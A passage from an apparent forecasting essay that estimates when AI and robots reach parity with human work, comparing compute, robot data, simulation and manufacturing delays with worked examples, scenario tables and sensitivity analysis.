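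Most of these hours don't come from robots either. GEN-1's main dataset contains no robot data, because people recorded it by wearing cheap sensors while they worked. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has only 3,500 hours, or less than five months. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years of real robot data in four years, but from machines that sort packages. The gap in 2026 therefore ranges from about 1,800-fold to more than 200,000-fold, depending on what counts as relevant data.

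Money could close the smaller gap fairly quickly. There are 876 million hours in 100,000 years. As an illustration, 146,000 people each recording 1,500 hours a year could produce that much data in four years. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $18 billion, or about 2% of what the industry spends on AI chips and data centres in one year. Teleoperation would cost more because every operator also needs a robot.

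It is harder to say whether robots need as much data as language models do. Language models learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages from their 100,000 years of data, and a robot model can inherit much of that knowledge by starting from an existing vision-language model. People learn to do housework within about 20 years, most of which they spend on other things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* uses the human example to argue that an AI could design a learning method that needs far less data and would carry over to real-world tasks. But a child feels everything it touches and sees the results of its actions, while a wearable camera records only part of this. Generalist AI also found that data quality and diversity matter more than the number of hours.

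The amount of robot data required affects the forecast date as much as the data's growth rate does. If 1,000 years of varied data are enough, Generalist AI's dataset needs 4.1 more doublings, which would take until mid-2030 at one doubling a year or spring 2028 at two. If 100,000 years are needed, those dates become early 2037 and autumn 2031. No published result shows which requirement is closer to the truth, so a forecast should include both.

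### How much reliability more data buys

A modeller also can't predict how often a robot will drop a plate from a count of hours alone. Researchers have only recently started to fit scaling laws to robots for this purpose. Sartor and Thompson (2024) presented *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, their review of 198 papers, as the first study to quantify such laws for large robot models.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm on different numbers of demonstrations and measured how often it failed. The results fit a power law:

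failure rate = k / N^a

N is the number of demonstrations, k is a constant and the exponent a measures how quickly extra data removes failures. When the arm had to push a square peg into a hole, a was 0.72 with 10 mm of clearance but only 0.19 with 4 mm. When it had to stack two slender blocks, a ranged from 0.26 for the widest blocks down to 0.06 for the narrowest.

The figure for real robots is more encouraging, at least at first. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a two-armed robot learned to fold clothes from human demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 34% with 30 hours of data to 84% with 120 hours, so four times the data cut failures about fourfold, an exponent of about 1.

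The table gives our calculations of what these exponents imply for raising the success rate from 95% to 99.9%, which means removing 49 out of every 50 failures.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed for 10 times fewer failures | Data needed to go from 95% to 99.9% | Years, if data doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes, up to 120 hours | 1.0 | 10x | 50x | 5.6 |
| Peg with 10 mm of clearance | 0.72 | 24x | 230x | 7.8 |
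| Stacking the widest blocks | 0.26 | 7,000x | 3.4 million x | 22 |
| Peg with 4 mm of clearance | 0.19 | 180,000x | 880 million x | 30 |

The first two rows are close to the nine years estimated earlier from the driving trend for the same improvement. In the last two rows, demonstrations alone would never be a practical way to achieve that improvement.

The folding robot didn't improve at all between 120 and 160 hours, and finished at 82%. A power law fitted to the first 120 hours would have predicted about 88% at 160 hours, and the error would grow with every further hour. The paper attributes the remaining failures to situations that arise only when the robot acts for itself. An expert never tangles a shirt the way the robot does, so the demonstrations never show how to untangle it. The paper proposes that people step in and correct the robot while it works.

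Precision makes data needs grow even faster than a power law. Xu and colleagues find that

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, m and n are constants, and c is the finest clearance the system could ever manage, here 2.35 mm. Reaching 90% success takes about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 mm but nearly 30 million at 4 mm. (This is our arithmetic, with logarithms in base 2, for which their two formulas agree.) The second number extrapolates far beyond training sets of roughly 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so nobody should take it literally. In practice a developer would change the robot instead. A camera on the wrist or better demonstrations lower c, and conventional control software has long achieved high precision with no training data.

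Generalist AI's results suggest that factors other than data can greatly improve reliability. The company says average success on three tasks (folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners) rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1. Failures fell 36-fold while the amount of data almost doubled. If more data alone had caused this drop, the exponent would have been almost 6, far out of line with every other estimate. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, and the company lists several, including more compute and learning from the robot's own experience. Each result took only about an hour of robot data.

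These are a company's tests of its own product. A 99% success rate is also hard to establish, because a hundred successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 3%. To show 99.9%, a robot has to complete about 3,000 chores without a failure. Fifty robots doing 20 chores a day each could finish that in three days, so testing adds little delay unless the robots keep failing.

Other scaling laws, such as the power law Generalist AI reports, predict error in copying movements rather than success at a task. *Mind to Hand* (2025) finds that Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text also predicts the error of a robot model that sees the same recordings several times. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* finds that the numbers in such laws depend heavily on the task and the model's design. A modeller can therefore expect more data to help, but can't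 assume that an exponent from one task applies to another.

### Simulation and human video

A simulator could in principle supply unlimited robot data, much as models supply synthetic text, and for walking it already does. The robotics company Figure had a virtual copy of its robot practise walking millions of times, then transferred what it learned to a real robot, which could then walk. Understanding AI reports that Figure generated years of practice in a few hours. Walking skills can also transfer between different robots. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai et al. trained one model on about 1,000 simulated bodies and found that it could control real robots it hadn't trained on.

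Handling objects is much harder to simulate. When a hand grips a glass, the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces that nobody can measure exactly. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A grip that works in simulation can therefore slip in a real kitchen, a problem roboticists call the simulation-to-reality gap.

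Trial and error also needs some early successes to learn from, so simulation works best after real examples have taught the robot the basics. A virtual robot that starts by moving at random may never hammer in a nail, even in millions of tries. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers had to reward each small step, such as touching the hammer, and the robot still took 50 hours to learn an awkward technique. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better one in about six hours.

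Some researchers think enough variety in the simulated data can close the gap. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated movement in 94,200 different virtual settings, and the resulting model could do several simple jobs on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The team included only rigid and jointed objects, leaving cloth, food and tight insertions as open problems. In the household test defined earlier, this approach would help with clearing the table and loading the dishwasher, but it doesn't cover laundry or bed sheets.

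Human video is the other large source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but two-dimensional video doesn't show exactly where each finger is or how hard it presses. He doesn't expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) returned to the data shortage in January.

A month later, new results weakened that part of his case. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the position of the wrist and 21 points on each hand, and converted them into movements for a robot hand. The estimates were noisy, but the model's error in predicting hand movements still fell by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of data, from 1,000 hours to 20,000. Models with lower error also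 did better on a real robot in five tasks, including sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps.

The method needed only a little robot data in addition to the human data. Training used 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tabletop tasks, then usually 100 robot demonstrations of each new task. After some practice at other kinds of folding, the robot needed only one demonstration to fold shirts with up to 88% success.

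The constant improvement was measured at five dataset sizes, and it can't continue indefinitely because error can't fall below zero. The robot also stood still at a table. Even so, *EgoScale* and GEN-1 both support the conclusion that recordings of people can replace most of the teleoperation. The data delay may then be the time it takes to put cameras and sensors on enough workers. Start-ups are already trying to do this. In May 2026, for example, Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free so that it could film the cleaners' work.

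### Why robot models use so little compute

Developers train robot models on far less compute than they could, which suggests that a shortage of compute isn't what holds robots back. Epoch AI estimated training compute for 26 models tested on real objects and found that the largest typically used about 1% as much as frontier models in other fields in August 2025. Google and other companies behind these models train far larger ones for other purposes, so Epoch AI suspects that data and hardware limit how much compute is worth using.

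The comparison is rough. It counts all the compute that went into a robot model's parts, including the language model it started from. The most compute known to have been used for robot training alone was about 10^23 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the total for Grok 4, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5. But Epoch AI had to leave out models whose compute it couldn't estimate, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, and its figures stop in mid-2025.

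Data may not be the whole explanation. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that a robot has to react in real time using a computer that the manufacturer builds into every unit and pays for in advance. Developers therefore design the model to fit the chip. If data were the only obstacle, ending the shortage would let developers quickly raise robot training compute a hundredfold, which in the central case from earlier is worth about two years of growth in effective compute. They would gain less if the chip also limited the size of the model.

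### What robots can do in 2026

The most useful evidence on the second delay is Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026). It gives each task one of five grades, based on the performance of the robot that does it best without human control.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
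| Significant limits in lab | Robots show individual skills under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash, watering plants, connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting packages on a conveyor belt |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in a few real places | Delivering food, transporting a person inside a building |
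| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and it pays | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

No household task scored above the laboratory grades. The warehouse robots handle thousands of types of object with more than 99% reliability, but their owners can design the warehouse around them.

The main obstacle is transfer, which means working with new objects in new places without more training. Most demonstrations use a robot that engineers have tuned for one task in one setting. For example, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence can unlock a door with a key, but nobody has shown it opening a different lock. Laundry and tidying are the exceptions. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and the model could then tidy bedrooms and make beds in homes it hadn't seen, though often not at the first attempt. Harder kinds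 of transfer, such as loading a nearly full dishwasher or scrubbing a pan with dried food on it, remain untested.

Robots fold laundry more reliably when the items are simple and uniform. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, and the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A household basket mixes all of these, and even at 95% per item, a robot would fold 30 items without a mistake only about one time in five.

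Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main problem, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and few people mind how long the laundry takes while they are out. They are right about usefulness, but a parity test is stricter, since the robot has to finish as many chores in a day as a housekeeper does. Working 20 hours instead of 8 makes up for being 2.5 times slower, so even robots at the fast end of their range would fall short. But speed is improving quickly. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. If household robots that are five times slower than people sped up by the same factor, they would be 1.8 times slower, and the longer day would make up for it.

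Most of the progress reported since February doesn't concern homes. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help, but at a fixed workplace. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a model that controls a whole humanoid "from feet to fingertips", and a smaller one that can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. In August, the start-up Skild showed a model that picks up new tasks from people. The same month, Generalist AI released GEN-1.5, which can learn a task from a video of 3 to 12 seconds, according to Humanoid.guide, a trade directory whose description reads like an advertisement. All of these advances make it easier to teach a robot something new, but none of the results measures how reliably a robot works in a stranger's home. The September folding study, with its ceiling of 84%, found many failures even when the clothes and starting position varied only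 slightly.

Robots do much worse on broader measurements. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, which reports that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. This is so far from the 95% on T-shirts that the survey's figure probably covers a much wider range of tasks, most of which no company has tuned a robot for. The wider range is the relevant one for a forecast of general household work. *The One Nine Thesis*, by the blogger jacobrintamaki, predicted that robots would handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026, but the results published up to September fall well short of that.

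A modeller can turn these gaps into a delay by estimating how long each will take to close and using the longest estimate. The speed gap seems likely to close first. Reliability on familiar items may take a few years, since companies already exceed 99% on simple ones. The time needed for robots to become capable of working in any home is the least certain, because researchers have rarely measured this ability and there is no trend to extend.

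### Building the robots

Manufacturing delays the spread of robots but not the parity date, since the household test needs only a few dozen of them. Epoch AI's second report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), estimates the length of that delay. It puts 2025 output at about 16,000 humanoid robots, with production doubling every six months. At that rate, factories would make roughly 75 million humanoids a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the rate, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

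To find a more realistic limit, they compared world production of each component with the number that a robot needs. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest supply is of reducers, precision gear units that sit between a motor and a joint and trade speed for turning force. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and factories make about 3 million of them a year:

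3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Another type of reducer, common in elbows, gives the same limit of 500,000 robots a year, because 2 million are made annually and each robot needs four. Both estimates assume that every reducer goes into a humanoid, although other machines need them too. Skilful hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if the industry copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers. The limit would then be under 170,000 robots a year unless reducer production grew.

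Reducer production can grow because it doesn't require the clean rooms that chip production does. A company can build a factory in 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint, but usually needs more than two years in the West, or 6 to 10 months if it converts a car plant. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about as much factory space as 20 of Tesla's largest plants.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Historical comparisons support rapid but limited growth. In the Second World War, growth in American tank production rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year, and synthetic rubber took four years to become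 an industry.

The next table shows when the total number of robots would reach a given level if production doubles every year after 2030. We assume this one-year doubling time, which is within the 10 to 16 months that Denain and Rivière give for established types of robot after a surge in demand. We leave out robots built before 2031 and don't subtract those that wear out.

| Yearly production at the end of 2030 | 10 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
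|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2033 | 2036 | 2039 |
| 7.5 million | Late 2031 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 15 million | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 |

In this scenario the robots are capable at the end of 2027, but there isn't about one for every ten people until the late 2030s. Starting with 7.5 times the production brings each robot total forward by only two to three years.

Manufacturing scale does affect parity, because it affects price. A weekly visit from a professional cleaner in the United States costs about $175, or $9,100 a year. A $20,000 robot that did the same work would pay for itself in a little over two years, but a $130,000 robot, like Figure's humanoid, would take 14 years, before repairs. A robot could pass every other part of the test and still fail on cost until factories made enough of them to bring the price down.

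Manufacturing more robots would also ease the data shortage. If the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025 all worked 20 hours a day, they would record more than 13,000 years of experience a year, and 120,000 robots would close Goldberg's gap in a year. Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of Skild, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody will run that many robots until they are useful, and making them useful takes data. Once a first generation is good enough for real work, though, the data delay could shrink abruptly. Total hours would overstate how much useful data warehouse robots supply, since most of their work is repetitive.

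### Reasons the delays could be shorter

The estimates for humanoids may matter less than they seem, because a household robot doesn't need legs. Factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year (mostly vacuum cleaners) and 570,000 robotic arms. Two arms on a wheeled base could do most of the household test's chores on a single floor, but the robot couldn't climb stairs. It would need fewer of the reducers that limit humanoids, though its elbows would still need some. Better software can also make up for simple hardware. Physical Intelligence's robots do precise work with plain grippers, so manufacturers may not need hands as complicated as Tesla's.

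Robots could eventually help to build robots, but Denain and Rivière leave this out of their numbers because it would matter only after the first few waves of production. On their figures, producing 10 million humanoids a year takes only about 40,000 to 120,000 assembly workers, so assembly labour probably wouldn't be the bottleneck anyway. The larger gain would come from using robots to build factories and component plants faster.

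They also assume that human engineers run the expansion. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from an American policy institute, considers what could happen if advanced AI did some of this work. A sufficiently advanced general model might build a simulator that reproduces friction accurately, infer the hand movements missing from existing video, or invent a training method that needs little new data. Any of these would avoid the slow collection of recordings, so extrapolating a robot scaling law could badly underestimate progress. The data delay would then depend on when AI R&D is automated, a link that a model leaves out if it sets the delay at a fixed number of years.

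So far there is little sign of it. The blogger ameliakmichael, who wrote the essay, acknowledges that coding agents haven't dramatically sped up robotics, which may mean that nothing replaces real-world data. In tests by Anthropic, general models handled objects far better when they could call on a specialised robot model than when they controlled the arm directly. But the pair still did worse than the robot model alone, except on tasks it couldn't do by itself. Newer general models supervise much better than older ones, and the best close most of that gap, so this evidence could soon be out of date.

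Even if software solved manipulation in January 2028, new robot factories would still have to be built. The first in China could open between July and October of that year, but most new Western ones could not open before 2030.

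## Combining the inputs into dates for different kinds of work

Because developers can collect data while compute is still growing, a simple combined model takes the longer of the compute and data delays. It then adds the time for manufacture, since few companies will build millions of household robots before the robots can do the work:

years to parity = the longer of (compute delay, data delay)

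years to wide deployment = years to parity + manufacturing delay

The compute and data delays each equal a gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude gained per year. The manufacturing delay applies only to robots. "Wide deployment" here means that factories make a few million robots a year.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. As in the simplest model, compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, which together add 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. The data that people have to supply (work marked by experts, or recordings for robots) grows 4x a year, or 0.60 orders of magnitude. These growth rates are close to published estimates or recent trends, but the gaps are guesses.

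| Kind of work | Compute gap (orders of magnitude) | Compute delay | Data gap (orders of magnitude) | Data delay | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3 | 2.8 years | None | None | 2.8 |
| Other computer work | 4 | 3.7 years | 2 | 3.3 years | 3.7 |
| Household manipulation | 5 | 4.6 years | 3.5 | 5.8 years | 5.8 |

With a start date of October 2026, parity arrives in summer 2029 for software, mid-2030 for other computer work and summer 2032 for housework. Manufacture takes another three years, so household robots reach wide use in mid-2035, 8.8 years from the start. The binding constraint is compute for both kinds of computer work and data for housework.

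The three-year manufacturing delay comes from Denain and Rivière's scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027. If robots become good enough only in 2032, three years may be too long, because Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to at least quadruple their output of reducers by 2030 even without a surge. That would support production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. The manufacturing delay therefore depends partly on the parity date, and the simple model ignores this.

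### What happens when growth slows

The next table changes the growth rates and the amount of robot data that people have to record. All figures are in years.

| Scenario | Software | Other computer work | Housework | Housework, wide deployment | Binding constraint for household parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.8 | Data |
| Compute grows 2x a year | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.4 | Compute |
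| Robot data grows 2x a year | 2.8 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 14.6 | Data |
| Both slowdowns | 3.9 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 14.6 | Data |
| Synthetic data supplies one order of magnitude of robot data | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 7.6 | Compute |

Slower compute growth delays software by 1.1 years but housework by only 0.6. Enough compute for housework arrives 1.8 years later, but for the first 1.2 of those years there would not have been enough robot data anyway. When robot data also grows slowly, slower compute growth adds no delay to housework.

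The same overlap limits the value of synthetic data. If synthetic data supplies one order of magnitude of the robot data, the data delay falls from 5.8 years to 4.2, but parity comes only 1.2 years earlier because compute still takes 4.6 years. A second order of magnitude would not bring parity any closer unless compute also grew faster.

The forecast for other computer work is the least stable, because its compute and data delays are only about five months apart. If the supply of expert-marked work grew 2x a year instead of 4x, the data delay would double to 6.6 years and parity would come almost three years later. A modeller who reported only that compute was the binding constraint would leave out this sensitivity to data.

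### When one input can replace another

Taking the longest delay assumes that extra compute can't make up for missing data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) describes compute and data as partly complements and partly substitutes. Frontier models need large amounts of both, but developers can use some compute to generate synthetic data. Synthetic data still can't fully replace varied real data for new fields or for unusual cases, which are common in housework.

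To see how much this matters, suppose that each order of magnitude of compute beyond the requirement replaces half an order of magnitude of robot data (an invented rate). Household parity then comes when

robot data gained + 0.5 × (effective compute gained − 5) = 3.5

with every quantity in orders of magnitude. In the central case, parity moves only from 5.8 years to 5.3, because there is little time to build up spare compute. When robot data grows slowly, it moves from 11.6 years to 7.1. If compute growth slows as well, the date becomes 8.7 years, so the compute slowdown that cost housework nothing in the table now costs 1.6 years.

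A constant exchange rate is probably too generous, since Qin and colleagues found that repeating text helps larger models less. They also distinguish training limited mainly by compute, by data or by model size, and an input that helps in one case may help little in another. For the slow-data scenario, an estimate between 7.1 and 11.6 years is more defensible than either figure.

For robots, some researchers have directly measured how many simulated samples it takes to match a real one. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a study of four tasks found that fewer than 1,600 simulated samples did as well as 200 real ones, a ratio of less than 8 to 1. At 8 to 1, meeting nine-tenths of a data requirement with simulation would take about 7,200 simulated samples for every 1,000 real samples required. That may be affordable, since simulated samples are cheap. But the simulated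 and real setups were closely matched, and *Physical AI* warns against expecting the same ratio elsewhere.

The share of training that can come from a simulator also seems to be limited. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), a robot's success at picking up and placing a cup fell from 95% to 60% as the simulated share rose to 99.5% and then 99.9%. The synthetic-data scenario above needs a share of only 90%, but supplying two and a half orders of magnitude would take 99.7%, which is within the range where the robot got worse. This result covers only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that synthetic data can fill the whole gap.

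The data requirement may fall, as the compute requirement does. *Physical AI* describes robot models that matched the best published results on a simulated benchmark after training on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen for their effect on performance. A one-off saving of that size would cut the household data delay by about 0.8 years. If better methods reduced the requirement by a factor of 1.5 every year, the delay would fall from 5.8 years to 4.5 and compute would become the binding constraint. The worked example leaves out such progress, so its household date may be too late.

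### Robots without robot data

The data delay could also not apply. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave nine general-purpose language models direct control of a real two-armed robot. The models received camera images and chose where each gripper should move next, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The six tasks included stacking bowls and putting a cap on a pen, and models earned partial credit for completing some steps.

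Among models released between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days, and the best models scored 45% to 48%. Five of the nine models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but none stood up both bottles in another task, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the arm's reach. Leet and colleagues conclude that the models aren't yet precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks reliably within the action limit.

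The doubling time is a poor basis for a forecast because scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves room for only about one more doubling. A model also kept credit for a step it later undid, and the tasks took place on a fixed table. But these results make it harder to treat robot data as entirely separate from general AI progress. Leet and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups, although it needed tens of minutes and tens of dollars.

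A modeller can include this possibility as a second route to parity. The slowest requirement sets the date for each route, and the forecast is the earlier of the two dates. If a general model could do housework with no new robot data but needed 7 orders of magnitude more effective compute instead of 5, it would reach parity in 6.5 years. The central forecast would stay at 5.8 years, because the ordinary route is faster, but the slow-data forecast would fall from 11.6 years to 6.5. A modeller who forecasts a very late household date is therefore assuming that every alternative to collecting robot data fails or takes just as long.

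### Inputs that move together

Each scenario in the table changes only one growth rate, but the inputs affect each other. For example, if compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, algorithms improve by only 1.7x a year and every compute delay is twice as long as it would be with 4x growth. Software then takes 5.6 years instead of the 3.9 in the table, and housework takes 9.3 instead of 6.4.

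AI progress can also increase the supply of robot data. In *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra agents do much of the work of building simulations. An agent takes a picture of a scene and an instruction, reconstructs the objects, and writes a program that makes a simulated robot do the task. The system runs the program with the objects in different places and keeps the successful attempts, and a video model makes them look real. Because the simulator records every movement, nobody has to steer a robot or label the video.

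On three tasks, real robots trained on this data did better than robots trained on raw simulation, and nearly as well as robots trained on an equal number of real demonstrations. The method works only when the agent can write a program that succeeds in the simulator, so it will probably help less with tasks that are hard to simulate, such as changing bed sheets. But better coding agents should be able to write programs for more tasks, so the forecast date for housework would depend partly on progress in software.

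A modeller could represent the link by letting robot data grow faster once AI reaches parity in software. If growth rises at that point from 4x a year to 10x (another invented figure), household parity comes in 4.6 years instead of 5.8, and the compute and data requirements are met at almost the same time. If robot data grows only 2x a year before software parity and 10x after it, household parity comes in 5.4 years, less than half the 11.6 years in the table. A slowdown in compute would then delay household parity even when data was the binding constraint, because the agents that speed up data collection would arrive later.

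More robots in use would provide more data too. In an experiment that *Physical AI* describes, one robot took about 174 minutes to learn to succeed 80% of the time, while four robots that shared their experience took 72. The four robots learned only 2.4 times as fast as the one, so a modeller shouldn't assume that useful data grows in proportion to the number of robots.

### Single scenarios and Monte Carlo simulation

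Correlation also matters when a modeller replaces single values with probabilities. Suppose compute and data each have a 50% chance of being sufficient within five years. The chance that both will be sufficient by then is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if the same events drive both, so that either both are sufficient in time or neither is.

Suppose that, in the worked example, the household compute gap is equally likely to fall anywhere from 3 to 7 orders of magnitude, and the data gap anywhere from 2 to 5. The growth rates stay fixed, and the central values are the same as before.

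| Household parity, in years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent gaps | 4.4 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Perfectly correlated gaps | 3.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

When the gaps are independent, the median is later than the central scenario's 5.8 years because either input can delay parity. Correlation between the gaps brings the early dates forward most, since an early date requires both gaps to be small. Correlation doesn't change the 90th percentile here, because the data gap alone determines dates that late.

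In the simulation with independent gaps, data is the binding constraint in 73% of runs and compute in the other 27%. Faster growth in compute would therefore bring household parity forward in that 27% of runs, although it has no effect in the central scenario.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a larger difference between a central scenario and a simulation. He models whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. That requires progress in both the share of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency, meaning how much research it does per unit of compute. Fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other, so the return on each must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so the acceleration sustains itself in a single scenario with those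 values.

In his Monte Carlo simulation, this happens in only 49% of runs, because the estimate for efficiency barely passes the threshold and either return could be too low. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of runs. The simulation therefore gives stronger evidence about which constraint binds than about whether the acceleration happens. The same could be true of a parity-date model.

Scenarios are easier to check than Monte Carlo simulations because anyone can redo the arithmetic and see why a date changed. A simulation that draws every input independently can look more rigorous than a handful of scenarios while leaving out the most important links between inputs. A reasonable compromise is to draw the uncertain inputs at random and calculate the linked ones from them, for example by making algorithmic progress depend on compute.

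### What published models combine

No published model appears to combine compute, data and embodiment in one calculation of parity dates. *GATE* comes closest in scope, but neither it nor the AI Futures Model has a separate term for data or robots. *GATE* treats tasks as complements, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the whole economy.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives separate dates for cognitive and physical work, but calculates both from compute alone. His numerical example assumes that an hour of physical work needs 10 million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that compute grows about 22% a year. AI can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.1. If compute grew 4x a year, the same formula would give 1.7 and 13.3 years, so the distant date for physical work comes largely from a very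 low growth rate. Bara also seems to use an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as a yearly total, so neither date is usable as a forecast.

He lets some physical tasks require infinite compute, which means no amount of compute can automate them. This can represent a shortage of data or good robot hands, but it models a delay as a permanent barrier, even though companies can collect data and improve the hands.

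At the other extreme, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model only the number of robots. They assume about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a billion in 2050, and base the timing of growth between those dates on a Morgan Stanley projection for the United States. Rescaled to the world, that projection implies about 8 million humanoids in 2034 and 22 million in 2036. These figures are broadly compatible with the worked example's wide deployment in 2035, but they don't independently support it, because the paper assumes that useful robots arrive on schedule.

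Their model has a separate term for robots that build robots. This process can sustain growth in the number of robots only if each robot helps to make more than one new robot before it wears out. They have no production data to estimate the term from, and they find that the date when humanoids outnumber people depends strongly on the scenario.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls for more models that connect effective compute, AI capabilities and the economy, and lists as an open question whether developers can collect or generate enough data to keep scaling. For physical work, the main obstacle to a combined model is a lack of suitable measurements. *Physical AI* notes that most published curves plot a robot's performance against hours or demonstrations, which often repeat much the same experience. Few relate performance to the total amount of real interaction and also count the simulation and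 human effort involved. Without such curves, a modeller can assume a robot data gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude but can't tell whether the true figure is 2 or 5.

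## Finding which assumptions move the dates most

The size of the robot data gap is one of many numbers that a modeller has to guess. Sensitivity analysis shows which guesses affect the forecast date most, and therefore which numbers are most worth measuring better. The ranking depends partly on the method, because each method treats the other uncertain inputs differently.

### Three methods on one example

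The earlier robot data estimates are a convenient test case. The table shows how long, counting from April 2026, Generalist AI's dataset would take to reach 1,000 or 100,000 years of recordings.

| Data required | Data doubles once a year | Data doubles twice a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 4.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 100,000 years | 10.8 years | 5.4 years |

The simplest method changes one input at a time and holds the others at default values, which is misleading when an input's effect depends on the others. For example, if the default requirement is 1,000 years of data, faster growth brings the forecast date forward by about two years. If the default is 100,000 years, the same change brings it forward by 5.4 years. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Tom Davidson's 2023 model objected to its sensitivity analysis for this reason. The reviewer asked instead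 for each input's average effect over all values of the other inputs, and for the combined effect of each pair.

Conditional medians come closer to showing which assumptions move the dates most. The modeller fixes one input, draws the others at random and takes the median date, then repeats this with the input fixed at another value. If the four waits are equally likely, raising the requirement increases the median wait by five years, from 3.1 to 8.1, while changing the growth rate moves it by 3.7 years.

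However, a median doesn't show the spread of dates. For example, allowing for the possibility that a general AI model could do housework without robot data left the central household forecast unchanged but made the slow-data forecast five years earlier, so this possibility would mainly change the late dates.

The third method splits up the variance, the average squared distance of the dates from their mean. The share due to one input X is its Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

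Sobol index of X = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

T is the wait, and E[T | X] is the average wait once X is known. In the example, the data requirement accounts for 60% of the variance and the growth rate for 33%. The remaining 7% comes from their interaction, because the growth rate matters more when the data requirement is high. A "total" index adds an input's interactions to its own share, giving 67% for the data requirement and 40% for the growth rate. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

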